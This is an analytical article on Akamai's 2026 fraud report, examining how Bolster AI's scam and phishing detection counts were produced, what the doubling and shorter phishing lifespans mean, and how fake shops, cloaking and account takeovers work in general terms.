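# Akamai's 2026 finding that online scams outnumber phishing, and the part AI plays

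## What Akamai reported in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Akamai, an American company that delivers and protects web traffic for other businesses, reported that detections of online scams had passed detections of phishing for the first time. Akamai uses "scam" for schemes that get victims to hand over money directly, such as fake online shops, and "phishing" for posing as a trusted brand to steal passwords or other data. Scam detections doubled from 3.2 million in July to September 2025 to about 6.4 million in April to June 2026. Phishing also rose, by 61%, over the same period.

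The figures appear in *AI-Driven Digital Deception: The Fraud and Abuse Report 2026*. Akamai says AI played a large part in the change.

### The companies behind the figures

Akamai runs servers around the world that sit between its clients' websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and blocking hostile traffic. Its *State of the Internet Reports* draw on the work of its Security Intelligence Group to summarise attack trends by region and suggest defences. Some editions cover ransomware, and others cover attacks on web applications or floods of traffic that knock a site offline. The previous year's edition on fraud, *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025*, defined fraud as "the use of deception for unlawful gain" and dealt mainly with AI bots, automated programs that visit websites in bulk. The 2026 edition also covers the abuse of customer accounts, from fake registrations to hijacked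 logins, but most of the headlines were about the scam count.

That count comes from a partner, Bolster AI, a company in Santa Clara, California, that finds brand impersonation online and gets it removed. Bolster says it handles the detection, campaign analysis and removals, while Akamai provides its network, which lets a scanner view a suspicious page as though from the victim's own country.

Bolster AI published its own release the same day, *Online Scams Surpass Phishing for the First Time, Akamai Report Finds* (2026), which credits the finding to Bolster's threat intelligence. The two announcements report the same count, so they do not corroborate each other.

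Both publishers also sell protection against the fraud they report on. Bolster's business is removing fakes, and in March Akamai (2026) launched Brand Guardian, which finds and takes down sites that impersonate Akamai's clients. This is normal in the security industry, where the companies with the best view of an attack are usually the ones that clients pay to stop it. The commercial interest is still relevant when Akamai moves from counting fraud to explaining it.

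### What counts as a scam and what counts as phishing

Muncaster's *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (2026) reports that Akamai's scam category typically includes fake stores, investment scams, tech support scams and payment fraud. An investment scam takes deposits for a scheme that does not exist. In a tech support scam, a caller or a pop-up window warns of a fault in the victim's computer, and the scammer charges for the repair. Fake stores are the everyday case. For example, someone sees an advert for half-price running shoes, pays on a site that looks like the brand's outlet, and never receives the shoes.

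Akamai defines phishing as the attempt to steal credentials, authentication information and data by impersonating a brand. A common example is a text message that seems to come from the victim's bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page. After the victim enters a password, the criminal must still get into the account or sell the login to make money.

These two examples are very different, but plenty of real fraud falls between them. *Las estafas online alcanzan un récord y superan al phishing tradicional* (Inversor Latam, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the report, includes fraudulent job offers and counterfeit event portals among the scams. Yet a fake employer often wants the applicant's personal details more than any payment, and *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes fake job adverts from the report that led applicants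 to phishing forms. A fake shop can keep the buyer's card number as well as the price of the shoes. *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes scams as persuading people to send money or disclose sensitive information, and disclosure is the whole aim of phishing. Anyone who publishes separate totals has to count such a site as either a scam or phishing, and the definitions that Muncaster relays do not make clear which.

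A criminal setting up a fraudulent site often begins with a look-alike domain, a web address that resembles a real brand's. The pages may come from a phishing kit, a ready-made, reusable package of pages and scripts. Many sites use cloaking, which shows harmless content to security scanners and the fraudulent page to intended victims. Bolster AI describes pages that appear in full only to visitors from a particular country or with a particular language setting, and that come up blank for anything resembling a scanner in a data centre.

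If a monitoring system gets past this and classifies the site as malicious, that counts as one detection. The number of detections doesn't measure victims, losses or criminal groups. A single group can account for hundreds of detections, and a fake shop that never made a sale adds as much to the total as one that robbed thousands of people. The monitoring company can then report the site to the registrar that sold the address, the host that stores the pages or the platform that carried the advert. If one of them removes the material, that is called a takedown. The lifespan of a phishing campaign is how long the monitoring company finds it active.

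In credential stuffing, criminals run programs that try passwords leaked from one service on many others, because people reuse passwords. Account takeover is when a criminal gains control of someone else's existing account, by credential stuffing or another method.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from text and can write and converse. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. A criminal can use an LLM to draft a scam message in ten languages but still has to do the rest of the work, some of which an agent could take over.

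### The headline counts

Bolster's systems made about 3.2 million scam detections between July and September 2025, and about 6.4 million between April and June 2026. Steady growth between those two quarters would be roughly 26% a quarter.

Scams overtook phishing in the first quarter of 2026, according to Inversor Latam and *De tiendas falsas a empleos inexistentes* (Ramírez, 2026), an article in the Mexican business magazine *Expansión*.

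How far ahead are they? Muncaster gives the growth of phishing only as a percentage, but the other figures put limits on the totals:

- Scams were still behind in July to September 2025, so phishing detections in that quarter must have exceeded 3.2 million. Adding 61% gives a floor of about 5.2 million for April to June 2026.
- If scams kept their lead through April to June 2026, phishing detections in that quarter stayed below 6.4 million. Taking the 61% back off gives a ceiling of about 4.0 million for July to September 2025.

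Phishing therefore rose from between 3.2 and 4.0 million detections to between 5.2 and 6.4 million. This assumes that the 61% increase covers the same two quarters as the scam figures, which is the natural reading of Muncaster's article. In the latest quarter, scams then outnumbered phishing by at most about 1.2 million detections, or about 23% of the phishing total, and possibly by much less.

By the same arithmetic, scams and phishing together grew by about 80%, whichever end of the range is right. That growth seems more important than scams overtaking phishing, because it doesn't depend on where Bolster draws the blurry line between the two categories, though it does depend on how Bolster searches and counts. Reclassifying some fake job offers could change the date when scams overtook phishing, or mean that they hadn't.

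### Akamai's explanation

Akamai gives one reason for the growth in scams and a different set of reasons for the growth in phishing.

Akamai's explanation is that scams make more money. Inversor Latam names higher profitability as the driver, and Muncaster writes that criminals are concentrating on more direct ways to make money from victims. A fake shop takes the victim's money at the checkout, while someone who steals a password still has to turn it into money and may fail. But this cannot be the full explanation, because a fake shop was also a shorter route to money than a stolen password five years ago. If criminals moved towards scams in late 2025 and early 2026, something else probably changed, such as the cost of building a convincing shop or the ease of putting adverts in front of buyers. Some of the rise could also come from Bolster detecting more of the scams that already existed.

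For phishing, Akamai names reusable kits, industrialised infrastructure and AI. Pogorelec describes criminals who reuse the same kits, hosting and payment systems, so that a replacement site can appear within hours of a takedown. Muncaster quotes Akamai listing three uses of AI: page templates that vary, lures in many languages, and evasion that depends on who is visiting, a form of cloaking. Akamai describes the effect as "drastically lowering costs while bypassing legacy defenses". It also attributes a fall in the average lifespan of phishing attacks, from 48 days to 22, partly to AI.

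In Muncaster's account, AI helps to explain the 61% rise in phishing, and the search for direct profit explains the doubling of scams. Readers who take the report to mean that AI doubled online scams are confusing the two explanations. On its page of reports, Akamai introduces this one with a broader claim that covers both scams and phishing: "AI is accelerating the pace and scale of digital fraud". But neither Muncaster nor Lagonsin says how many of the detected sites AI helped to build, and phishing kits were in circulation long before LLMs. The counts alone cannot establish Akamai's claim about AI. It may well be right, but it is best read as the judgement of a company that sees a great deal of fraud and sells protection against it.

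Muncaster quotes Patrick Sullivan, Akamai's chief technology officer for security strategy, arguing that AI agents and synthetic identities are changing how customers deal with brands, and that criminals exploit the same channels. Sullivan names two results. One is "business logic abuse", the dishonest use of a site's legitimate functions, such as refunds or welcome bonuses. The other is "zero-click data exfiltration", the theft of data without any action by the victim. Both are very different from a fake shoe shop, and the 6.4 million detections are not evidence about either.

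### Loose versions in the press

Several accounts of the report are imprecise about the dates. Akamai's lower figure for fraud detections is from the summer of 2025, so its figures do not show that detections doubled "during 2026", as the summary above Ramírez's article claims. Showing that would require a starting figure from January to March 2026, and scams had already passed phishing in that quarter.

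Muncaster writes that detections doubled between July 2025 and June 2026. The dates are correct, but readers could easily mistake this for a year-on-year comparison. Detections doubled from the first quarter of that period (July to September 2025) to the last (April to June 2026), nine months later. A year-on-year figure would compare April to June 2026 with the same months of 2025. If growth had been steady at the same pace, it would show detections at about two and a half times their level a year earlier, so "doubled in a year" might understate the trend. But fraud also varies with shopping periods, holidays and big events, and comparing two different times of year cannot show how much of the rise is seasonal.

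Lagonsin gives the figures of 3.2 and 6.4 million without the periods they cover, so a reader could take them for annual totals. Inversor Latam reports in one sentence that scams overtook phishing in the first quarter and that they rose to 6.4 million, as if they had reached that level by March. They reached it in the quarter that ended in June.

Muncaster's article also refers at one point to 6.4 million "online scams", but the figure is a count of items that a monitoring system classed as malicious. Nearly every account uses the words "for the first time", which Lagonsin qualifies as the first time in Akamai's data. Another organisation that defined scams and phishing differently, or counted complaints from victims, could have found more scams than phishing years earlier.

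## How the detections are counted and what the doubling means

Bolster's count of scams goes up when criminals put up more fraudulent pages, but also when Bolster searches in more places, gets past more cloaking or widens its definition of a scam. The quarterly totals alone don't show how much each of these contributed to a rise, but the way the system works gives some clues.

In March 2026 Bolster AI described the usual routine for dealing with phishing: detect a suspicious address, visit it in a controlled environment, capture what it shows, classify it and take it down. Bolster can count a page only after classifying it, so a change to any earlier step can change the total.

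### From a suspicious address to a detection

Security researchers submit suspicious addresses to CheckPhish, Bolster's scanning community. Paying clients also submit addresses and pass on emails that their own customers have reported. Bolster's software collects links from the attachments, images and QR codes in these emails, according to Bolster AI's help page *Abuse Mailbox*. Abhilash Garimella, the company's head of research, writes in *Why We Wrote the 2026 Fraud Trends and Predictions Report* that large brands receive tens of thousands of reported emails a month. Bolster confirmed that about one in three of the submissions it analysed were phishing.

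A new client can therefore raise the count with no change in crime. If a large shoe retailer signs up, Bolster starts looking for fake outlets that may have been online for months.

New CheckPhish members probably explain little of the doubling. Bolster AI's *Phishing Insights Center*, a page of public counters, listed 60,303 users in mid-October 2026 and 61,213 by 24 November. At that pace, membership would grow by about 11% in nine months. Daily scans fell from 5.9 million to 5.1 million between the two dates. These figures come from after the period in Akamai's report, so they are only a rough guide to it, and the counters don't cover paying clients.

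A cloaked site may show its fraud only to visitors from one country, so a scanner connecting from elsewhere can miss it. Clients choose up to two countries for a standard scan, according to Bolster AI's *Scanning URLs with Bolster*. Premium Scan, a newer option that only some clients had in February 2026, can check one address from several locations. Each extra location can reveal scams that already existed.

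But clients' use of Premium Scan is too limited to explain millions of detections. Bolster AI's *Phishing and Fraudulent Site Detection API*, a guide for programmers who connect to the scanner, gives a limit of 20 premium scans a day for each brand, or about 1,800 a quarter. To add a million detections in a quarter, about 550 brands would have to use every scan and find fraud every time. If better visits did raise the total, the improvement was probably in the scanning that Bolster runs itself.

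After a scanner visits a site, it captures the page. If it records a blank page or a harmless decoy, it may pass the site as safe, which Bolster calls a "false clean" result. Bolster has been exploring a method it calls adaptive recapture, in which the system treats a blank page as a warning sign and tries again from another location. Each false clean that it corrects adds a detection of a scam page that was already online.

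Bolster then gives each address one of twelve verdicts, including "phish", "scam", "gambling", "suspicious" and "clean", so a fake shop that steals card numbers cannot count as both a scam and phishing in the same scan.

The definition of "scam" is less clear. In Bolster's guide for programmers, the "scam" verdict covers gift card, survey and tech support scams. Akamai's category also includes fake stores, investment scams and payment fraud. Either Bolster used a broader definition for Akamai than the one in its guide, or Akamai's category combines several verdicts. If Bolster broadened the definition between July 2025 and June 2026, that could account for some of the growth, though nothing in the guide shows that it did.

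It is also unclear whether the scam total includes gambling sites. Gambling was the largest category on the public counters in October, with 155,481 entries, but the guide lists it as a separate verdict. The distinction matters because a gambling site may be illegal in the visitor's country without cheating anyone. The counters also listed 34,393 error pages. Some of these may be cloaked scams, and others may be sites that had already gone offline.

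Clients can dispute a verdict, and they must do so before they can request the removal of a page labeled "suspicious." A client who wants such a page removed therefore has to argue that it is phishing or a scam. If more clients do this, the number of detections could rise.

The last step is the count, where repeats could greatly inflate the total. Clients can have Bolster revisit an address every four hours, which adds up to 132 visits over 22 days. Bolster can recognise repeats, since Bolster AI's *Dispute API* describes a system that rejects duplicate addresses within a single request. An earlier annual report from the company also counted "unique" pages. The quarterly totals probably don't include every visit, though the public documents do not rule it out.

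### What one detection is

Pogorelec describes a retail scam with more than 1,200 look-alike .shop domains on a single server address. This could be counted as one campaign, more than 1,200 domains or, if each shop had ten product pages, more than 12,000 web addresses. Neither Muncaster nor Lagonsin explains which of these Akamai means by a detection, and Bolster's public documents do not settle the question.

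A detection is most likely a single web address, which usually means one page. Bolster's scanner classifies each address separately, and Bolster AI's *2024 State of Phishing & Online Scams* (2024) counted 13.4 million "unique phishing and scam pages" in 2023.

The size of the totals also suggests that Bolster is not counting domains. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), an annual study by a consulting firm, found just over 1.5 million domain names used in phishing attacks in a year. Bolster made more than three times that many phishing detections in April to June 2026 alone. A gap this wide is easier to explain if many detections share a domain, though Bolster may just find more phishing than Interisle.

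Bolster's wording is too loose to confirm this. The download page for its 2024 report describes the same year's data as "over 36 million phishing and scam sites", nearly three times the number of unique pages. Elsewhere in its summary, Bolster attributes 48.9 million items of "tracked phishing activity" to the United States alone. *Bolster Research Phishing in Focus 2024 Mid-Year Report* (2024) instead counts "new phishing sites", at more than 38,000 a day, or about 3.5 million a quarter. That is in the same range as the phishing detections for July to September 2025, so the two counts may use the same unit.

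The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counts phishing sites by the unique bases of their web addresses, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

If each detection is a page, the total can grow even when the number of shops doesn't. A criminal who switches from a template with ten pages per shop to one with twenty could double the detections from the same shops. Cheap page-building tools make that plausible, but no published figure shows how many pages an average fake shop had in either quarter.

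### How far ahead scams are

Akamai's figures leave a range of possible totals for phishing. The table works out what each end of that range would mean.

| | Lowest possible phishing count | Highest possible phishing count |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, July–September 2025 | 3.20 million | 3.98 million |
| Phishing, April–June 2026 | 5.15 million | 6.40 million |
| Scams' share of the total at the start | 50% | 45% |
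| Scams' share of the total at the end | 55% | 50% |
| Growth of the combined total | 1.81-fold | 1.78-fold |

Scams' share of the total rose by about five percentage points in either case. Phishing still accounted for between 38% and 43% of the added detections, so the headline about scams overtaking phishing makes the change sound more one-sided than it was.

The date when scams overtook phishing can narrow the range. Scams were still behind in October to December 2025 and first moved ahead in January to March 2026. If both counts grew at a steady rate, scams gained about 7.5% on phishing each quarter. To match those dates, phishing must have started between about 3.4 and 3.7 million detections and ended between about 5.5 and 6.0 million. Scams would then have led by roughly 450,000 to 860,000 detections in April to June 2026.

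That lead is small for two categories with such an unclear boundary. Reclassifying one page from scam to phishing narrows the gap by two, so reclassifying half as many pages as the gap would erase the lead. Under steady growth, that is between 3.5% and 7% of the scam detections. Even with phishing at its lowest possible level, it is under 10%.

Fake shops that harvest card details could easily make up that share. The payment pages in the .shop campaign that Pogorelec describes, for example, collect card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. But nobody has published how many detections fall into both categories. If those shops were counted as phishing in every quarter, scams would probably still overtake phishing, but later, as long as scams kept growing faster.

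### How much the count can swing

Bolster's public counters suggest that the real numbers fluctuate much more than an assumption of steady growth allows. On 11 October 2026, the counters showed 1,547,750 scams and 456,833 phishing items. Six weeks later, on 22 November, they showed 519,204 scams and 281,297 phishing items. Scams had fallen by two-thirds, and their share of the total had dropped from 77% to 65%. That drop in share is more than twice as large as the shift over the three quarters in Akamai's comparison.

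Bolster does not label the period these totals cover. Both end at midnight on a Sunday, so they may be weekly. Thirteen weeks at the November level would come to about 6.7 million scams, close to Akamai's 6.4 million for April to June. If the totals are weekly and in the same unit as Akamai's, the one week in October produced almost a quarter as many scam detections as all of April to June.

Entries in the online store category rose from 26,416 to 29,427 between the two dates, so fake shops did not cause the drop of one million. Gambling entries fell by about 81,000, a small part of the drop. Bolster doesn't break down the rest.

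Two server addresses in the October list had exactly 29,889 entries each, and neither was among the top addresses in November. The identical numbers suggest that both addresses hosted the same set of pages. A single operation or shared hosting service may be able to add tens of thousands of entries and then disappear from the list.

A quarterly total smooths out some of this, but the lead was so small that a few large bursts could still decide which category is ahead. They are less likely to explain the doubling, which added 3.2 million detections. Weekly figures for the whole period would show whether the rise was gradual or came from a few spikes.

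In the two snapshots, scams were 3.4 times as numerous as phishing in October and 1.8 times in November, whereas Akamai's figures for April to June allow a ratio of at most 1.24. Scams may have pulled further ahead over the summer, or the public counters may use different data from the report's or define scams more broadly. The counters are therefore better evidence of how unstable the count is than of the trend.

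### Phishing campaigns that end sooner

Phishing campaigns lasted an average of 48.3 days in October to December 2025 and 22 days in April to June 2026. This drop changes what the rise in phishing detections might mean.

Criminals could launch many more phishing campaigns and still have fewer online on a given day if the campaigns were shorter. The number live at any moment equals the number that start each day multiplied by their average lifespan in days, a standard result in queueing theory called Little's law. If 1,000 campaigns started each day and lasted an average of 48.3 days, about 48,300 would be live at once. If 61% more started each day but lasted an average of only 22 days, about 35,400 would be live, or 27% fewer.

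The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Detections rise and fall in line with new campaigns. If each campaign now has more pages, the number of campaigns grew by less than 61%, and the fall in live campaigns was larger.
- Campaigns start and end at a fairly steady rate within each quarter.
- The average lifespan covers the same kind of campaign in both quarters.
- The two changes cover the same period. They don't quite, because the 61% starts a quarter earlier. With steady growth, phishing would have risen by about 37% between the two quarters in the lifespan figures, and the number of live campaigns would have fallen by 37% as well.

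Fewer live campaigns would not necessarily mean fewer victims. A text message about an unpaid parcel fee does most of its damage soon after it arrives, so a site that closes after three weeks may already have defrauded almost as many people as it would have if it had stayed open.

Shorter lifespans can also push up the count. A gang that wants one fake bank page online at all times needs about 1.9 pages over a 91-day quarter if each lasts 48.3 days, and about 4.1 if each lasts 22. With the shorter lifespan, the same operation would produce 2.2 times as many detections, a larger increase than the 61% rise in phishing. Some of the growth, and conceivably all of it, could therefore come from criminals replacing pages more often. This explanation works only if the lifespan figure describes individual pages. If a "campaign" is a whole series of replacement sites, the gang would count as one long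 campaign.

The same effect may have raised the scam count, since Pogorelec reports that fake shops can return within hours of a takedown. Neither Muncaster nor Lagonsin says how long scams last, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Why lifespans fell

Lagonsin attributes the shorter lifespans to attackers rotating their infrastructure more quickly. Bolster AI's *Phishing Stats and 2026 Outlook* likewise describes criminals moving between domains faster than traditional blocking can respond.

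Defenders may also have become faster. In the same document, Bolster writes that automated takedowns can deal with fraudulent sites in hours rather than days or weeks. Bolster's scanner schedules pages with a phishing or scam verdict for takedown within 24 hours. Muncaster quotes Akamai on security teams that use AI to cut investigations from days to under an hour. If many defenders adopted tools like these in early 2026, the lifespans of fraudulent sites would have fallen even if criminals had changed nothing.

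The average doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, and each can cause the other. A criminal whose sites disappear within a day has good reason to prepare replacements. It would help to know whether each site went offline before anyone reported it or after a host or registrar acted on a complaint. Bolster already shows its clients average and median takedown times for phishing and scam links, so it probably has much of the data. Until it publishes a breakdown, Akamai's view that criminals are rotating sites faster is reasonable but unproven.

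An average lifespan of 22 days is odd given a 24-hour takedown schedule. The average may include campaigns against brands that do not pay Bolster, or the time before anyone noticed a site. A few very old sites could also raise it. Bolster's 2024 report describes a network of more than 6,000 phishing sites, discovered in June 2023, in which some sites had been active since 2020. If 99 sites last 10 days and one lasts 1,000, the average is about 20 days. Removing the old site would halve the average without changing how long a typical site survives. A median would be much less sensitive to such outliers.

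Recent campaigns may also look short because Bolster had less time to watch them. A campaign that began on 20 June could show a lifespan of at most ten days in data that ended on 30 June. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose campaigns lasted 48.3 days on average in both quarters, started at an even rate and had the same chance of ending on any given day. If Bolster stopped watching on 30 June and recorded how long each new campaign had lasted by then, the average for April to June would be about 27 days. If it included only campaigns that had already ended, the average would be about 22 days, which is the figure Akamai reported.

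The exact match is probably a coincidence, because real lifespans don't follow such a tidy pattern. But the calculation shows that a cut-off in the data could produce the whole fall alone, if Bolster followed the campaigns from late 2025 for longer than the ones from spring 2026. If it followed both groups for the same length of time, both averages would be too low, but the fall would still be real. Bolster also had time to avoid the problem, since Akamai published four months after the last quarter ended. The cut-off is only a possible explanation, but anyone quoting the 22-day figure should want to know when Bolster stopped observing the campaigns.

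Better detection is a weaker explanation for the fall in average lifespan, because it can account for only part of it. Akamai advertises that its Brand Guardian product finds "short-lived, automated campaigns early", and catching brief campaigns that scanners used to miss would both raise the count and lower the average. But if 61 newly visible campaigns were added to 100 with an average lifespan of 48.3 days, the average would fall only to 30 days, even if the new ones lasted no time at all. A fall to 22 days would also require the original campaigns to end sooner, or a change in how Bolster measures them.

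### Did Bolster simply get better at finding scams?

Akamai launched Brand Guardian, its service against impersonation, on 25 March 2026, a week before the quarter in which scams reached 6.4 million. Akamai lists third-party data feeds and new domain registrations among the things the service monitors. In its own announcement, Bolster AI (2026) said that its technology powers Brand Guardian, and that the combined system observes attacks from the victim's perspective. That should mean fewer false clean results and so more detections. (Akamai's product page also compares Brand Guardian with Bolster as though the two were rivals, without mentioning that one runs on the other.)

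The timing makes this a reasonable suspicion, but there are good replies to it.

Scams had already overtaken phishing in January to March, almost all of which came before the launch. Brand Guardian cannot have caused the crossover unless the companies were using the joint technology earlier. Bolster also said in March that the partners were still exploring adaptive recapture, with "meaningful engineering ahead", so it may not have been running at scale by June.

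Phishing is also a useful comparison, because the same system counted it and it grew more slowly. Extra clients, scans and locations should generally turn up more scams and more phishing. If the 61% rise in phishing came entirely from improved detection, and that improvement inflated both counts by the same proportion, scams would still have grown by 24% (2 / 1.61 = 1.24). Bolster's description of the partnership is mostly about phishing pages that hide from scanners, so better capture might even have raised the phishing count more.

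The slower growth of phishing does not rule out a change in detection coverage, because some changes would affect the scam count much more than the phishing count. Examples are signing several large retailers, improving the software that recognises fake shops and searching social media more thoroughly. Social media is a real possibility because Inversor Latam includes fraudulent job offers on social networks among the scams. Bolster's ordinary web scanner cannot check social media addresses, so the company uses a separate tool for them. Using that tool more widely would add scams that previously went uncounted. There is no public evidence that any of these changes caused the rise.

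### The commercial interest

Akamai and Bolster have a shared product to sell, Brand Guardian. When it launched, Akamai argued that scammers were creating fakes so quickly that businesses could hardly keep up manually. Seven months later, Akamai's report described faster and more numerous attacks, the problem Brand Guardian is supposed to solve.

The companies' interest is documented, but there is no evidence that either distorted the figures. It more likely influenced which figures they published and how they presented them. Counting detections produces larger and more alarming numbers than counting confirmed victims. Shorter lifespans make slow manual takedowns look inadequate, whether criminals or defenders are responsible. Akamai also advertises that its automated takedowns are 99.99% accurate, but that figure applies to removals, not to the 6.4 million scam verdicts. An outside researcher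 with a random sample of a few hundred detections could estimate how many were fraudulent and how many were correctly categorized.

### The season and the World Cup

The comparison also sets a late summer quarter against a spring one, and activity can vary widely within a year. In August 2023, Bolster found a record 2.2 million malicious sites, about twice the monthly average. If August was also a peak in 2025, the starting quarter was unusually high, and the doubling understates the growth. Bolster calls September to November some of the busiest months for phishing, but it attributes only 20% of the year's phishing and scam activity to the three months before the December holidays, less than the 25% that an even spread would give.

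The football World Cup began on 11 June 2026, so the April to June quarter included the run-up to the tournament and its first three weeks. Pogorelec describes several sites from Akamai's report that impersonated official ticketing and hospitality portals for a major sporting event. Some asked for passport details as well as payment, supposedly to arrange delivery or entry.

World Cup scams must have added something to the total, but there is no published count of them. To account for the whole doubling, they would have had to produce 3.2 million detections, which seems far too many for one tournament. A few hundred thousand is more plausible, and could explain much of the lead over phishing in that quarter, but not why scams were already ahead in January to March.

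## How the scams are built, hidden and turned into money

The .shop campaign in Akamai's report used at least 1,200 addresses but was close to being a single shop. Every domain led to the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Pogorelec reports that the sites also shared a payment page design, as well as HTML and JavaScript, the code that lays out a page and makes it respond to clicks.

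One server can host thousands of domains because a browser sends the site's name with each request. So the criminals had to build the shop only once. To open another, they could register a new domain, point it at the same server and perhaps change the logo.

Removing the shops one at a time therefore achieves very little. At 20 suspensions a day, registrars would take two months to close all 1,200 domains, even if the criminals registered no new ones.

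Shutting down the shared server would close every shop at once, but the criminals would still have the page code, the domain names and probably the system that receives the card details. They could copy the pages to another host and point the domain names there. This is how a replacement can appear within hours of a takedown, which Lagonsin says happens "in some cases".

The fake ticket portals had a similar design. Several sites sent whatever visitors typed to one collection system, so if a host removed one of them, the others kept working.

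Sharing has a drawback for the criminals, because it leaves traces. Bolster AI notes that they change web addresses constantly but often reuse scripts, redirects and the addresses that receive stolen logins. One confirmed page can then lead an investigator to the rest. Someone who found a single fake .shop store could look up what else was on its IP address, for example. (Ordinary businesses share servers too, so the IP address alone proves little.)

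A campaign of this size is unsurprising, given how many look-alike domains well-known brands attract. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company finds over one million online fraud cases in past year* reports that BrandShield, a company that looks for fakes online, found 5,878 fake or suspicious domains involving the watchmaker Omega, 5,134 linked to Nike, 4,987 to Labubu toys and 4,041 to the iPhone. Some of the suspicious domains may belong to fans, resellers or speculators and never be used for fraud.

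### Domains with a clean record

Criminals register look-alike domains in bulk and leave them dormant for weeks or months. Many security filters treat very new domains as suspicious because fraudsters often buy a name and use it the same week. By the time the criminals turn a dormant domain into a shop, it has some age and no complaints against it.

Dormancy also gives the criminals a few hundred older domains in reserve. After a takedown, they can switch to one that filters already allow, whereas a newly registered domain would look suspicious at first.

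Bolster can't classify a domain as a scam while it is empty, so a shop it detected in May 2026 may stand on a domain that criminals bought in January. Part of the rise in Akamai's figures for April to June could therefore reflect decisions made in the winter. That would fit sites aimed at the World Cup, because criminals knew its date well in advance.

Criminals who don't want to wait can put phishing pages on compromised websites, which Pogorelec says lets them exploit the trust an established address has earned. A dentist's website, for example, might have a copy of a bank's login page in a folder that nobody at the practice opens. The registrar can't suspend the domain without taking the dentist's whole site offline, so someone has to reach the owner or the host and get the page deleted.

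Scammers can also use free hosting. According to *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* (Udinmwen, 2026), about one in eight phishing addresses aimed at American financial firms in the first half of 2026, or roughly 5,000, used it. Another 3%, or about 1,200, were with a new "bulletproof" host in the Seychelles, which reached that share within six months. Bulletproof hosts tolerate abuse and ignore complaints, so takedown requests sent to them are likely to fail. The mix of hosts may be different for fake shops.

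### Hiding the page from everyone else

A cloaked site can use a visitor's location and browser information to decide which page to show, according to Pogorelec. For example, a shopper in Madrid might see half-price trainers, while a scanner in an American data centre is served a blog about running at the same address.

Besides turning away visitors from data centres, some sites load the fraudulent page only after a delay, send the visitor through a chain of other addresses first, or show a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, according to Bolster. Legitimate sites use the same puzzles to keep bots out. Bolster doesn't say how many sites use each method.

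Cloaking can mislead people as well as scanners. If the shopper in Madrid complains to a registrar in another country, an employee there may open the address, see a blog about running and conclude that the complaint is a mistake. Bolster similarly compares cloaked fraud to marketing campaigns that target one country, because people elsewhere never see the fraud and can't raise the alarm.

Cloaking must also lose the criminals some sales, since a victim who is travelling or browsing over an office network may get the harmless version of the site. Criminals presumably accept this because a site that stays up longer can make up for those lost sales.

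### How victims arrive

Scammers still have to bring visitors to their hidden pages. In one campaign in Akamai's report, a paid advert on social media sent people to a counterfeit app marketplace. The app they downloaded there collected sensitive information and abused its permissions (the access a phone's owner grants an app). An app with access to text messages, for example, could read the login codes that many banks send.

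That scheme needs more cooperation from the victim than a fake shop does, because the victim has to follow the advert, install the app and approve its requests. The advantage for the criminals is that taking down the marketplace website stops new downloads but does not remove the app from phones that already have it.

Fake job offers on four major social platforms led to phishing forms. Job seekers expect to give an employer their address, date of birth and work history, so the scammers needed no elaborate excuse to ask for them. Scammers who asked for passport details on ticket sites had to give a reason, so they said the details were needed for delivery or entry to the event.

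Bolster AI says victims increasingly come across fraud during ordinary activities. It describes fraudulent pages that people reach through search results and adverts, messages about approving a document, and login prompts that look like a normal part of the working day. Many people who reported them weren't sure whether they were looking at fraud.

Adverts and search results give scammers an advantage over text messages from unknown numbers, because the victim is already looking for something. Someone who searches for sold-out tickets, for example, wants to find a site that has them. The platform can vet an advert before showing it, but it earns money by showing the advert unvetted.

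### A payment or a password

Scammers get money sooner from a victim's payment than from a stolen password, but they still have to move it where it can't be recovered. A bank transfer often goes to a mule account, whose owner passes stolen money on, and the victim's bank may trace or freeze the money. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Evolving Threats Beneath The Surface* (2026), based on 2025 data from the company's fraud-screening network, reports that more stolen money was leaving the UK as fraudsters used international transfers to avoid the stricter checks on domestic ones. The main destinations included Spain, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Card payments carry a different risk for scammers, because the buyer can dispute the charge when the goods don't arrive.

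A victim may also pay again in a recovery scam, in which someone offers to get the lost money back for a fee. Muncaster cites a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, in which 78.9% of general consumer scam victims had paid a third party that promised to recover their money, repair their credit or catch the scammer. The figure was 6.5% among scam victims who had been in touch with the Center. Some of those third parties may have been honest, and people who contact a support organisation probably differ from those who don't. But the first figure is so high that a list of past victims must be valuable to a scammer.

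### From a leaked password to a stolen purchase

Phishing takes more steps. For example, a criminal might have a million email addresses and passwords from an old breach at a games forum and want to get into accounts at an online shoe retailer.

Most of those million people have never bought shoes there, so the criminal may begin with account verification, which means finding out which email addresses have an account at the retailer. A program still has to check a million addresses, but this can attract less attention than a million failed logins. Lagonsin writes that such checks may look less disruptive than a full attack, so the retailer may not notice until the larger wave arrives.

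The next step is credential stuffing, in which the program tries each forum password on the matching retail account and gets in wherever the customer used the same password for both.

Once logged in, the criminal can take over the account. Pogorelec describes attackers changing the account details and recovery settings, which makes it harder for the owner to get back in. The attackers may find saved payment methods, reward points and personal information. The owner may learn of the takeover from a purchase notice, missing reward points or a password that no longer works. The retailer then has to deal with disputed charges and refunds, and restore the owner's access.

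Most of the original list is useless by this stage. Suppose 5% of the million people had an account, 1% of those had reused a working password, and one in five of the accounts the criminal got into held anything worth taking. That would leave 100 accounts. These proportions are invented, but real lists shrink in the same way.

A criminal with a phished password can skip much of this, so phishing can lead to account takeover in fewer steps than old breach data. If the victim typed the password into a copy of the shoe retailer's login page, the criminal already knows that the account exists and that the password probably works. Verification and stuffing matter when the criminal tries the same password on other sites.

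Reward points attract thieves because many customers rarely check them and are unlikely to notice a theft. In a guest column in Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026), a report on attacks against retail and travel businesses, Pam Lindemoen of the industry group RH-ISAC calls inactive accounts the biggest single target for takeovers. Thieves use the points to book hotel rooms or buy expensive goods that they resell at a discount.

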